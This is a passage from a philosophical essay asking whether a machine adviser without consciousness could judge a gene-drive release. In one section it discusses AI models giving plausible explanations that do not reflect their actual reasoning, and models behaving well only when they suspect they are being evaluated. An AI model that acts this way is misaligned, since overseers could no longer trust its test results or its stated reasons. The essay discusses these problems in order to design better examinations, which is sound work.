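They could borrow an explanation from Carruthers himself, who thinks that consciousness has a vital coordinating role and that reflection affects what people do. When the official asks herself "what if the neighbouring country objects?", the question engages her memory, emotions and ability to plan all at once. Her verdict may form unconsciously, but it forms after these have responded, so on this view the conscious rehearsal still matters. If this is right, people would choose better, at least sometimes, when they have time to think a decision over.

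### Cars, apartments and word puzzles

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis reported the opposite in 2004 and 2006. In his experiments, people read about several cars or apartments, each with a list of good and bad features. Some then had a few minutes to think about the choice, while others spent the time on an unrelated task. The best option was the one with the most good features. In six experiments by supporters of his theory, 62% of the distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

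Dijksterhuis concluded that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, and that people facing a complicated choice should therefore turn their attention to something else. The press reported this as advice to sleep on important decisions.

Other researchers could not reliably reproduce the result. In 2011 supporters of the theory pooled the existing studies and found a small average advantage for distraction. They concluded that its size depended on details of the method, including whether the distracting task was a word search or a set of anagrams. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) then reported a much larger experiment under the conditions that were supposed to favour distraction most.

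The participants were 399 students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had done his original studies. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word searches. They chose correctly 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the word searches, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers calculated that someone who had thought no effect and an effect of the size supporters had reported equally likely should now favour no effect by 7.83 to one.

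Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from experiments of this kind. Distraction was significantly better in 12, deliberation in 4, and neither in the other 45. On average, distraction was better by 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small studies, which are the most likely to produce flukes. When the researchers corrected for small studies that had probably found the opposite and gone unpublished, the advantage fell to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero.

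Doctors are a better comparison for expert officials than students choosing cars. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined the four available studies of medical decisions and estimated that distraction improved them by 0.14 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.43, so the true effect could well be zero or slightly negative. Dijksterhuis had suggested that experts gain most from unconscious thought. In these studies, however, distraction seemed to make experts slightly worse (−0.14) and novices slightly better (0.24), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

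Later work has not shown the original claim to be right. FABBS's *Think, Blink, or Sleep on It* (2019) summarises a review by Marlène Abadie and Laurent Waroquier, who found that snap decisions about complex matters often turn out worst, and that whether deliberation or distraction works better depends on the information and the question. Tidikis and Stenson (2023), in *Deliberation-Without-Attention in Solving Insight & Analytic Problems*, argue that critics have paid too little attention to the type of problem and the distracting task. They may be right about other kinds of problem, but the Amsterdam experiment used a problem and a puzzle that supporters had recommended. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) reports that publications on the theory have slowly fallen since 2011, while citations continue to rise.

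Deliberation did not lead to better decisions either, which is a problem for the view that conscious thought improves them. One explanation is that the participants deliberated very little. Amsterdam students who could think for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, and in one of the medical studies the doctors typically took seven. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people made up their minds while reading and that those who deliberated only looked for support for their choice, in which case the experiments compared what people did after they had decided.

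The task is also a poor model of the decision about the mosquitoes. Students saw each feature for two and a half seconds and had to choose from memory. With a pencil, they could have counted the good features and been right every time, so the task required hardly any judgement. A ministry has months, and it can reread the trial data, ask for more and listen to people who disagree. The experiments are good evidence against the advice to stop thinking, but we can learn little from them about deliberation of that kind.

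There are also problems where a few seconds of conscious checking would clearly help. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. About half of the students at top American universities, and about 90% at some less selective ones, get this wrong because they do not check their intuitive answer.

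### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career finding faults in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied people whose intuitions were very good. Klein found that experienced fire commanders hardly ever compare options. One plan comes to mind, they imagine carrying it out, and they adopt it if it seems likely to work. In another study, nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests detected it, but at first they could not explain how.

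Researchers then questioned the nurses about particular cases and identified the signs they were responding to, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers used these signs to train new nurses. The experienced nurses had made good judgements before anyone could explain them, but once the signs were made explicit, other people could learn and test them. This is a reason to value conscious reasoning even where it does not improve the original judgement.

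Kahneman and Klein agree that an intuition is skilled only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Experienced firefighters and neonatal nurses meet both conditions. People who predict share prices fail the first, because any public sign that a share would rise would already have raised its price. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term political forecasts over many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

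Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

Confidence is not a reliable sign of skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. He still felt sure after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no value.

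One-off technological choices meet the two conditions poorly. Nobody has yet wiped out a wild species with a gene drive, so no minister can have learned from experience when to do it. A minister who approved it might not see the results until decades after she left office, and she would never see what would have happened if she had refused. Collins, in *Expertise*, raises a similar doubt about company mergers, since a manager is unlikely to get many chances in a career to learn from clear results. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that even plentiful experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

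Expert judgement is more reliable on some parts of the decision than on others. Kahneman and Klein describe most professional expertise as "fractionated", meaning that people are skilled at only some of their tasks. An entomologist with thirty years of fieldwork may be reliable about whether a site suits a trial, but no better than anyone else at predicting how the local wildlife will look in twenty years. The ministry could reasonably trust her opinion of the site and ask for arguments and data to support her prediction about the wildlife.

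More deliberation will not solve the problem if the environment is the cause. Tetlock's experts had presumably thought hard about politics, but this did not help them make long-term forecasts. Staged trials are more promising because each step, from the cage to an island, provides the missing feedback by letting people compare their predictions with what happened. With a low-threshold gene drive, however, people have the least chance to learn in time from the step to the mainland, because they cannot recover the released mosquitoes.

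### Clinicians against formulas

For some decisions, people can use a formula instead of human judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence more accurately in almost every case, although they used only part of the available information.

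William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in "Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction" (2000), which covered 136 studies. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in only 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas, and clinicians did worse against them when they had information from interviews.

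Much of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg used each clinician's judgements to build a simple formula that imitated that clinician. When he tried both on new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the person it imitated. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it weighed the same scores the same way every time.

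*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing diseases were rarely superior to doctors' judgement in the few studies available. The rules were simple, so the review does not show what current AI systems can do. But it also found that choosing between a rule and a doctor usually involved a trade-off, because whichever ruled out the disease in more people also tended to miss more cases. Someone then has to decide how many missed diagnoses are acceptable to spare a given number of healthy people unnecessary treatment, and patients' records do not contain the answer.

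Success at prediction does not carry over to the choice of ends, because people can build and test a formula only if they have past cases in which they know the outcome. Records can show whether a patient relapsed, but not whether saving hundreds of thousands of lives a year justifies an extinction. Later events might show that an official was wrong about how many bats would starve, but they could not show in the same way that she cared too much about bats. In the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, somebody had already chosen what to predict.

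People also have to decide which facts a formula should take into account. The psychologist Robyn Dawes concluded from research of this kind that experts are good at knowing what to look at but bad at combining the information. For the gene drive, this suggests that people should decide which harms matter and what signs would reveal them, and that a model should do most of the arithmetic. Another difficulty is that formulas like Grove's were based on many similar cases. The closest cases to the gene drive are probably species that people have introduced to control pests, such as the cane toad in Australia, but they are not very similar to it.

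### What feeling might contribute

Dijksterhuis's experiments tested the effect of deliberation, which is easy to confuse with felt experience. All the participants were conscious throughout, including those distracted by searching for words in a grid. Even if the distracted participants had chosen better, this would have shown that people can choose well without attending to a problem, not that they can choose well without feeling anything. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the consciousness requirement.

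The comparisons with formulas are more relevant. A formula presumably has no conscious experience, so they show that accurate prediction does not require it. Conscious experience may still have helped the clinicians, since a formula differs from a clinician in many other ways, including its consistency.

Carruthers's own theory allows that feeling could affect human judgement. He thinks the students who wrote about tuition fees silently tried out several answers and gave the one that felt right. He follows the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argues that people choose partly by imagining their options and reacting to them emotionally. The official may do something similar when she pictures a child with malaria and then a forest without its bats. Her reactions would influence her verdict even if the verdict were unconscious.

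This fits Véliz's view that people weigh actions by imagining how they would feel. But Block's point about blindsight applies here, since the picture of the sick child also gives the rest of her mind access to information, and that access alone might account for the picture's effect. To test this, researchers would have to remove the feeling and leave the access intact, and nobody knows how to do that to a person.

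## Can judgement be defined by what it does, without consciousness?

A *functional account of judgement* defines judgement by the information it draws on, what it leads to and how it responds to reasons, without mentioning felt experience. This approach involves working out what a judge has to be able to do and then checking whether a candidate can do it, which is possible even though nobody can take away a person's feelings and see whether she still judges well. If such an account is correct, a being that feels nothing could judge, provided it had the right abilities.

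### Levy's zombies and Madva's reply

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong. By "conscious" he means access consciousness. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, explain his two conditions for this: the information must come to mind easily, and it must guide what the person does. Someone who meets both conditions can compare the information with her other beliefs and values. A sleepwalker cannot, and Levy thinks this is why people excuse her.

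Levy uses zombies to argue that felt experience is unnecessary. Madva sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Zombies feel nothing.
2. Zombies can do everything that people can do.
3. People can do whatever it takes to be morally responsible.
4. So zombies can do whatever it takes.
5. So moral responsibility does not require felt experience.

Madva thinks premise 2 assumes what Levy needs to prove. He follows Strawson, for whom holding someone responsible involves emotions such as resentment and gratitude. Madva imagines a man called Zed who has spells in which he feels nothing but behaves exactly as usual. During one of them, Zed tells an old friend, with tears in his eyes, how sorry he is. If the friend later found out about the spell, she might feel cheated and want to have the conversation again. Madva doubts that Zed apologised at all, and if he didn't, then apologising is something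 people can do that zombies cannot.

He also imagines Vera, who acts normally but enjoys being blamed and suffers when people praise her. Madva thinks she is less responsible than other people for behaving badly. He cites a study by Joshua Shepherd in which people tended to say that a humanoid machine with no sensations would not be responsible for its bad behaviour, even if it acted just like a human. But Madva admits that his side rests on intuitions as much as Levy's does.

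Zed's case is persuasive about apologies. But suppose that during one of his spells Zed had advised the ministry that the likely loss of bats was serious enough to delay the gene drive. His colleagues might want to go over his reasons again, but if the reasons were good, it is hard to see what repeating the advice with feeling would add. Madva grants that a zombie's claims about who deserves praise or blame would be exactly as reliable as a person's. Madva's examples therefore count much more against the claim that zombies can be responsible than against the claim that they can judge.

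He also doubts whether a zombie could understand what a reason is if it had never felt the force of one. Véliz raised nearly the same doubt, and Semler answered that responding to reasons does not require feeling them.

King and Carruthers think that Levy also asks too much. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is to blame, even though she was not aware of the date. This is a good objection to Levy's theory of responsibility, but she did not *judge* that the birthday was unimportant, so an account of judgement can keep his condition. King and Carruthers also say it would be disappointing if consciousness were necessary for responsibility and nobody could explain why. It is more likely to matter because it makes something else possible, such as control. If the same is true of judgement, examiners could look for that other thing directly.

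### Mindless morality

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went much further than Levy in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), which defends what they call "mindless morality". On their account, something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it responds. It is a moral agent if it can also do good or harm. Whether something meets these conditions depends on which facts an observer considers. A learning program seems to change its own rules when an observer looks only at its behaviour, but someone who reads the code may find that it has been following fixed instructions throughout.

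Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. People can identify a program as the source of some harm, then correct or delete it, without thinking it is guilty of anything. This seems sensible, and people already treat dangerous dogs similarly.

Floridi and Sanders's conditions would be far too broad as an account of judgement, though. A mosquito population that carries a gene drive interacts with its surroundings, changes without prompting and may evolve resistance to the drive. It could also do enormous good or harm. The population arguably meets all of the conditions, but it plainly judges nothing, because it never responds to reasons.

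### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an action if the process that actually produced it was her own and was *moderately responsive to reasons*. Moderate responsiveness requires the person to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. It also requires at least one possible situation in which the same process would lead her to act differently because she had good reason to.

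An adviser would fail the first part if it opposed the gene drive when a tenth of the bats would die, but not when half would. It would be responding to the number of bats killed, but nobody could make sense of the pattern.

Fischer and Ravizza deliberately made the second part easy to satisfy because they want to hold weak-willed people responsible, such as a man who sees every reason to stop drinking but hardly ever acts on one. That standard is too lenient for judgement. An adviser that recognised every good reason but let only one of them affect its verdict would be useless to the ministry, so a functional account should require that verdicts regularly follow the reasons.

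Fischer and Ravizza add that the process is a person's own only if she has come to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for praise and blame. This is a condition on responsibility, and an account of judgement can omit it even if seeing oneself this way requires feeling, as Madva could argue.

### Hills's six abilities

Someone could respond to reasons without understanding them, as a dog responds to a whistle. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills lists six abilities it takes to understand *why* something is right or wrong, and she doesn't mention experience in any of them.

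They can be used to test the adviser on the gene drive. The examiners should start with a case where they are confident of the answer. Suppose they agree that the ministry should not yet release a low-threshold drive on the mainland, because nobody could recall it and nobody has tried it outside a cage.

| Ability | What the examiner does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Gives the explanation above, then objects that the cage trials went well | Replies that there were no bats in the cages | Accepts the objection |
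| Give an explanation | Asks for one that would suit a village meeting | Explains the reason plainly and answers questions about it | Repeats the examiner's words |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Describes the drive and the trials without giving a verdict | Advises against a mainland release for now | Advises a release, or lists considerations and stops |
| Draw the conclusion in a changed case | Replaces the drive with sterile males, whose effect lasts one generation | Drops the objection that nobody could undo the release | Gives the same advice as before |
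| Find the reason for the conclusion | Says the ministry was right to wait, and hands over a long file | Picks out the two facts that matter | Picks out the cost of the programme |
| Find the reason in a changed case | Says it would be wrong to delay the sterile males | Says that delay costs lives and that the ministry could stop at any time | Repeats the reason for delaying the drive |

The examiners should invent many cases for each row, because an adviser may have read the answers to familiar ones. They should also change details that do not matter, such as the name of the village or the order of the evidence. If the advice changes too, the adviser is not responding properly to reasons, however sensible each answer sounds. If an adviser can explain the case against the drive but wrongly extends it to sterile males, it has probably learned an explanation that it cannot apply.

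Current chatbots would probably do well on a case this simple, and an official who signs permits without reading them would not. The examination is harder to mark when examiners disagree about the answer, as they would about whether an extinction is justified. They could still check whether the adviser notices the main considerations on each side, and whether it becomes less confident that the extinction is justified when they make the extinction more harmful or the malaria less deadly.

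Hills distinguishes understanding from knowledge. An official may know from a colleague she trusts that a release would be wrong, and still be unable to do most of what the table requires. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses the possibility that taking moral claims on trust seems odd because people should try to use their own moral understanding instead.

The list may be too short. An adviser could explain why a release would be wrong, and pass every row, without realising that the ministry should now arrange an island trial and keep handing out bed nets. The examiners could fix this by adding a row about what to do next.

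Paulina Sliwa raises a more serious objection in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She argues that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-personal experience matters for moral understanding. A woman who has nursed a child through malaria may well notice things in a plan that other people miss. If so, the examiners could collect examples of what such people notice, test whether the adviser identifies them too, and fail it if it doesn't. If the adviser missed nothing, Sliwa could still say that it lacked a kind of understanding, but the lack would make no difference to its advice.

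### Nobody can yet test a machine for consciousness

The ministry could give Hills's examination to an adviser this month, but it cannot reliably find out whether the adviser feels anything. This is the main practical argument for functional criteria.

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how strong the evidence for machine consciousness is. They took 13 views about consciousness, including global workspace theory, theories that stress biology or the control of a body, and the informal idea that something is conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person. For each view, they worked out which general features, such as attention or self-modelling, would count as evidence and how strongly. They linked these features to 206 more specific indicators and surveyed experts about how likely the language models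 of 2024 were to have each one.

The researchers then gave every system the same starting probability of being conscious, one in six, and updated it using the indicators. When they weighted the views by how plausible experts found them, the probability was 85% for humans, 49% for chickens, 8% for the language models and 0.6% for ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s.

They warn against concluding that the models had an 8% chance of being conscious. That figure depends heavily on the starting probability of one in six, which they chose partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. They are more confident in the direction and strength of the evidence. The evidence was 0.43 times as likely to occur if the models were conscious as if they were not, so someone who started at 50% would end up at about 30%. This is fairly weak evidence against consciousness in those models,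 and the models have since changed a great deal.

The views also gave very different results for the same language models, from 2% on the view that stresses similarity to living things to 57% on the view that stresses complex thought. Researchers cannot test the views against known cases, as they normally would, because nobody can directly observe whether another system is conscious. The figure for humans is only 85% because the model leaves out what each person knows about their own consciousness.

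Later work has not narrowed the range. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) got results for current language models from below 1% to about 80% by changing the assumptions. They stress that this shows how sensitive the results are to assumptions and is not a measured range.

Because of disagreements like these, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose in *Just aware enough* that people evaluate machines for *awareness* instead of consciousness. By awareness they mean the abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. An evaluator would profile what a system can register and act on in its own domain, without having to decide whether it is conscious. They prefer "awareness" to "access consciousness" because they think the latter would draw the evaluation of machines into disputes about consciousness and animal minds.

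This shows which properties people can test for, but not that judgement consists of those properties. A doctor who has no test for a disease should not conclude that her patient is healthy. Someone who thinks that judging requires experience could reasonably say that the ministry should rely on people, who are certainly conscious, while it remains doubtful whether machines are. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) takes a similar position on legal personhood, arguing that human-like rights require consciousness, that current neural networks are unlikely to have it, and that making AI systems legal persons would be disastrous. But doubt about machine consciousness is a reason for caution only if judging requires experience, and the doubt is not evidence that it does.

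### One standard for rights and another for duties

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, want to take consciousness out of the discussion. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can assign separately, wherever doing so solves a problem. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has done, because its owners are often out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognise its place in the lives of the local Māori. Nobody had to claim that the ship or the river was conscious.

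They also accuse people of using consciousness inconsistently. The possibility that an AI system is conscious is enough to start a debate about whether it should have rights, but when people discuss whether it could have duties, they ask for proof of an inner state, which nobody could ever provide. Leibo and colleagues infer that people use consciousness mostly as a rhetorical tool in these debates.

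The inference is weak. The two mistakes have different consequences, and a careful person might want to avoid both. She could be gentle with a machine because it might suffer and, out of the same uncertainty, refuse to give it authority because it might understand nothing. Different people may also be making the two arguments.

Leibo and colleagues make a better argument with their example of an executor. Suppose a woman's will names an AI system, trained on her diaries and messages, to settle disputes over her estate. Her family needs it to be faithful to her values, consistent, hard to manipulate and competent with money. None of these seems to depend on whether it can consciously form an intention. The same is true of most of the qualities the ministry wants in its adviser. Whether a competent adviser should also have the authority to decide is a different question.

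### How to pass without judging

A system can give correct answers for bad reasons. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one of them learned that patients with asthma were at *lower* risk. This was true in the records because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home might have killed some patients with asthma.

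Asking a system for its reasons might not reveal a mistake like this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions too. Like the people who chose between identical stockings, they gave plausible reasons for their choices and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. An adviser could therefore pass the rows on explanation even if its explanations had nothing to do with its verdicts. To catch this, the examiners have to change whatever the adviser cites as its reason and see whether the verdict changes.

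In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of a certain length. There are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build it, but it would pass any examination that fitted within that length. It would do this without weighing anything, and whatever judgement went into its answers would belong to the people who wrote them.

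Block's machine is a counterexample to the idea that judging is just giving good answers. A functional account can exclude the machine, because such an account also concerns how a system gets from the question to the answer. Chandaria and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's behaviour from the computation that produces it, which can differ between systems that behave identically.

Success on the examiners' cases also may not carry over to new ones. This is true of people too, but examiners already know a great deal about them. A medical student who passes her finals can almost certainly tell a patient from a visitor, although no examination checks this. Examiners can assume less about a machine, as Betley and colleagues found with the model they trained on insecure code. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of judgement in a machine than in a person.

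A system may also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently at other times. Even simple software can do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI system could do something similar without anyone having planned it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an advanced model it had tested nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. If such a model acts well only when it suspects a test, its test results are little evidence of how it would behave when working for a ministry.

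Fischer and Ravizza help explain what has gone wrong here by asking whether the process that *actually produces* an action responds to reasons. If an adviser used one process for examinations and another for real decisions, the examiners would have learned about the wrong one. The examiners could make the test cases harder to tell from real ones, or keep checking the advice after the ministry starts using it.

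Shortcuts, unfamiliar cases and faked examinations are reasons to doubt that a system has the abilities it seems to have, not that a system with those abilities would judge. So they count against behavioural tests that look only at a list of answers, but not against functional accounts. Sliwa and Madva do object to functional accounts themselves, but Madva's examples are mostly about responsibility, and neither identifies a decision that a being with all the right abilities would get wrong.

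Defenders of functional accounts must still give up some of the practical argument. If good answers are not enough, examiners also need to know how the system reaches them, which is much harder to find out than whether it passed. Researchers can learn something about this by changing the number of bats in the file, or by finding and altering the activity inside a neural network that seems to represent the bats, to see whether the advice changes. If the advice stayed the same however many bats died, the ministry would have good reason to think that the adviser had never weighed the bats, whatever it wrote about them.

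## Could a prediction of what people would judge replace their actual judgement?

Even an adviser that passed every examination might weigh bats against children differently from the people who have to live with its advice. Some proposals address this by keeping human values as the guide and calculating what people would decide if they thought a question through properly. The verdict is then still human in some sense, although no person has to reach it.

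### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

The idea comes from moral philosophy. Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) proposes that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would approve of it. Kawall describes the paper as perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all as vividly as if they were in front of it. It is also impartial and consistent, has no emotions directed at particular people, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth's theory concerns how such an observer would react, so none has to exist, just as a bridge has a breaking load even if nobody ever overloads it.

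Peter Railton applied a similar idea to what is good for an individual. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he wants milk.

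The better-informed self is an adviser here, not a model to copy. Michael Smith, who developed a theory of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994), later illustrated the difference with a squash player who has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual player to stay away because he might lose his temper on the way.

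These theories are about what makes a verdict correct, not how to reach one. But if they are right, actual deliberation is only a way of estimating what an idealised person would say. A more accurate calculation would be a better guide, whether or not the system that made it felt anything.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed having a superintelligent machine predict what people would judge. He distinguishes what people decide from their *volition*, which is roughly what they would decide if they were not mistaken. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him, because he wants the diamond.

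The machine would start from a detailed model of every living person's mind and all its other information. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. A villager might oppose a gene drive only because he believes the altered mosquitoes could pass the gene to people. Yudkowsky calls correcting such a belief a short-distance extrapolation, because the villager would readily accept the result once someone explained it. A verdict he would accept only after years of education is a medium-distance extrapolation, and one he would find incomprehensible is a long-distance extrapolation.

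The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He would also require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, though he was unsure whether this rule belonged in the first version. If people's wishes were too unpredictable, the machine would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

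Yudkowsky wanted the machine to predict what sort of system people would want to have running, and then to replace itself with that system, or with nothing if they would want none. Its first output would therefore be a choice of system rather than a list of policies.

In this plan, the only people who deliberate are the programmers, beforehand, and possibly a "Last Judge", whom Yudkowsky considers appointing to look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off. He wants to be sure that nothing in the calculation is conscious, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might *be* a person. He admits that this could limit how well the machine predicts individuals, and might bias its predictions systematically. But he thinks the machine might still predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to something.

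Predicting people's judgements partly avoids Véliz's objection that a being without feelings cannot value anything, because a machine would not have to value anything to predict what people would value. If Véliz is right, though, the machine might predict badly when a judgement depends on what a new experience would be like, because neither it nor anyone it had learned from would know.

Yudkowsky wants people to keep judging, and he expects them to vote directly on their own future once they are wise enough that their decisions match their volitions. Until then, he thinks the machine should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. This restriction protects people's independence of mind, but it leaves them unable to challenge the grounds on which the machine acts, which was Weizenbaum's complaint about much simpler computers.

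### Letting a machine find the values

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats Yudkowsky's proposal as one example of *indirect normativity*, which means giving a machine a standard for discovering the right values instead of a list of them. He argues that people are likely to get the list wrong. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken, and a list written two centuries ago might have permitted slavery. He says that if a superintelligence would be more likely than people to have true beliefs, people should defer to it whenever feasible.

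Bostrom also considers a standard that makes no reference to human wishes, in which the machine is told to do whatever is morally right. But if the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure, the machine might take human beings apart to make room for something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom would rather keep at least a galaxy for people, which is a reason to base the standard on what people would want. He worries, though, that their idealised wishes might turn out to be nasty too.

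Indirect normativity hands a machine much of the deliberation about ends, which Snell and the Vatican wanted people to keep. But someone must still choose the standard and decide whose wishes count, and Bostrom asks whether people should review the machine's plans before it carries them out.

### The long reflection

Like Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill worry about making today's moral mistakes permanent, but they want people to do the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) in which Ord imagines a time when humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe and can "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". He calls this the *long reflection*. MacAskill, quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, proposes that it begin once the risk of extinction is close to zero. *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum,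 cites his suggestion that it might last a million years.

On this view, people therefore need to actually deliberate, at least before making irreversible choices. For Ord, they can act without having to finish deliberating first, as long as they are confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step and avoid closing off options in the meantime.

Whether to release a gene drive is a much smaller decision than those Ord has in mind, such as how to settle other star systems, but it raises the same difficulty. At the 2024 rate, malaria would kill about six million people during ten years of reflection. A drive might save only some of them, but those who died could not benefit from a wiser decision later. Some of Ord's readers also ask why the reflection would need to be long if a trustworthy superintelligence could help. If the superintelligence could provide the conclusion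 in an afternoon, defenders of a long reflection would have to explain what people gain by reaching it themselves.

### Which better-informed self?

There may be no single conclusion to predict. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel asks how anybody could become fully informed about the lives open to her. Descriptions do not seem to be enough, because some lives can only be appreciated by living them. If she lived each life in turn, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Someone who had already lived as a celebrity could not find out what a quiet village is like for a person who has known nothing else. One could imagine wiping her memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but then her conclusion may depend on how she reacts to the shock.

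Connie Rosati made a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). Absorbing all this information might give a person a very different character. The changed person's advice would then be like a stranger's, and it is unclear why the original person should care about it.

Suppose a model extrapolates the opinions of a village near the proposed release. One run simulates the villagers after ten years' training in ecology, and another after ten years' work on a children's malaria ward. Both experiences would make the villagers better informed, but the training might well make them more cautious about the release, and the ward work less cautious. Somebody has to choose how much of each to include, and that choice could determine the result before the model is run.

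Yudkowsky proposes that the machine act only where the different runs agree. This would work for questions such as whether people want to be in constant pain. For the gene drive, the machine would probably do nothing. But doing nothing also has victims, and a rule that makes it the default already favours one side of the dispute.

He also hopes that a reasonable starting procedure would correct itself, because people's extrapolated selves could choose a better one. He concedes that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. In that case the programmers would have made an important choice that extrapolation could not check.

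### Does deliberation reveal values or change them?

Another objection is that people often have no settled view until they discuss a question. If discussion partly forms their values, there is no settled view for a machine to detect beforehand.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a change can be as predictable as a fact. A teacher may know quite well what her students will think of a poem after a lesson, even if they have not read it yet. Yudkowsky's procedure also includes people's effects on one another. Prediction is harder if the outcome depends on small things, such as who speaks first. A good model would then predict a 60% chance that the village ends up in favour and a 40% chance that it ends up against. That might be all there is to know until the villagers meet and settle the question.

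Discussion also helps people understand their verdict. Villagers who have argued about the drive understand, in Hills's sense, why they accepted it. They are better placed to notice when those reasons no longer hold, for instance if the bats start to disappear. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about his own proposal, that people who kept asking their extrapolated selves for answers might end up with no other way of finding them.

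### An experiment with an AI mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests the Habermas Machine, a system that combines prediction with real deliberation. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

In all, 5,734 adults in the UK took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. The members then ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce a new set of statements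 for them to rank.

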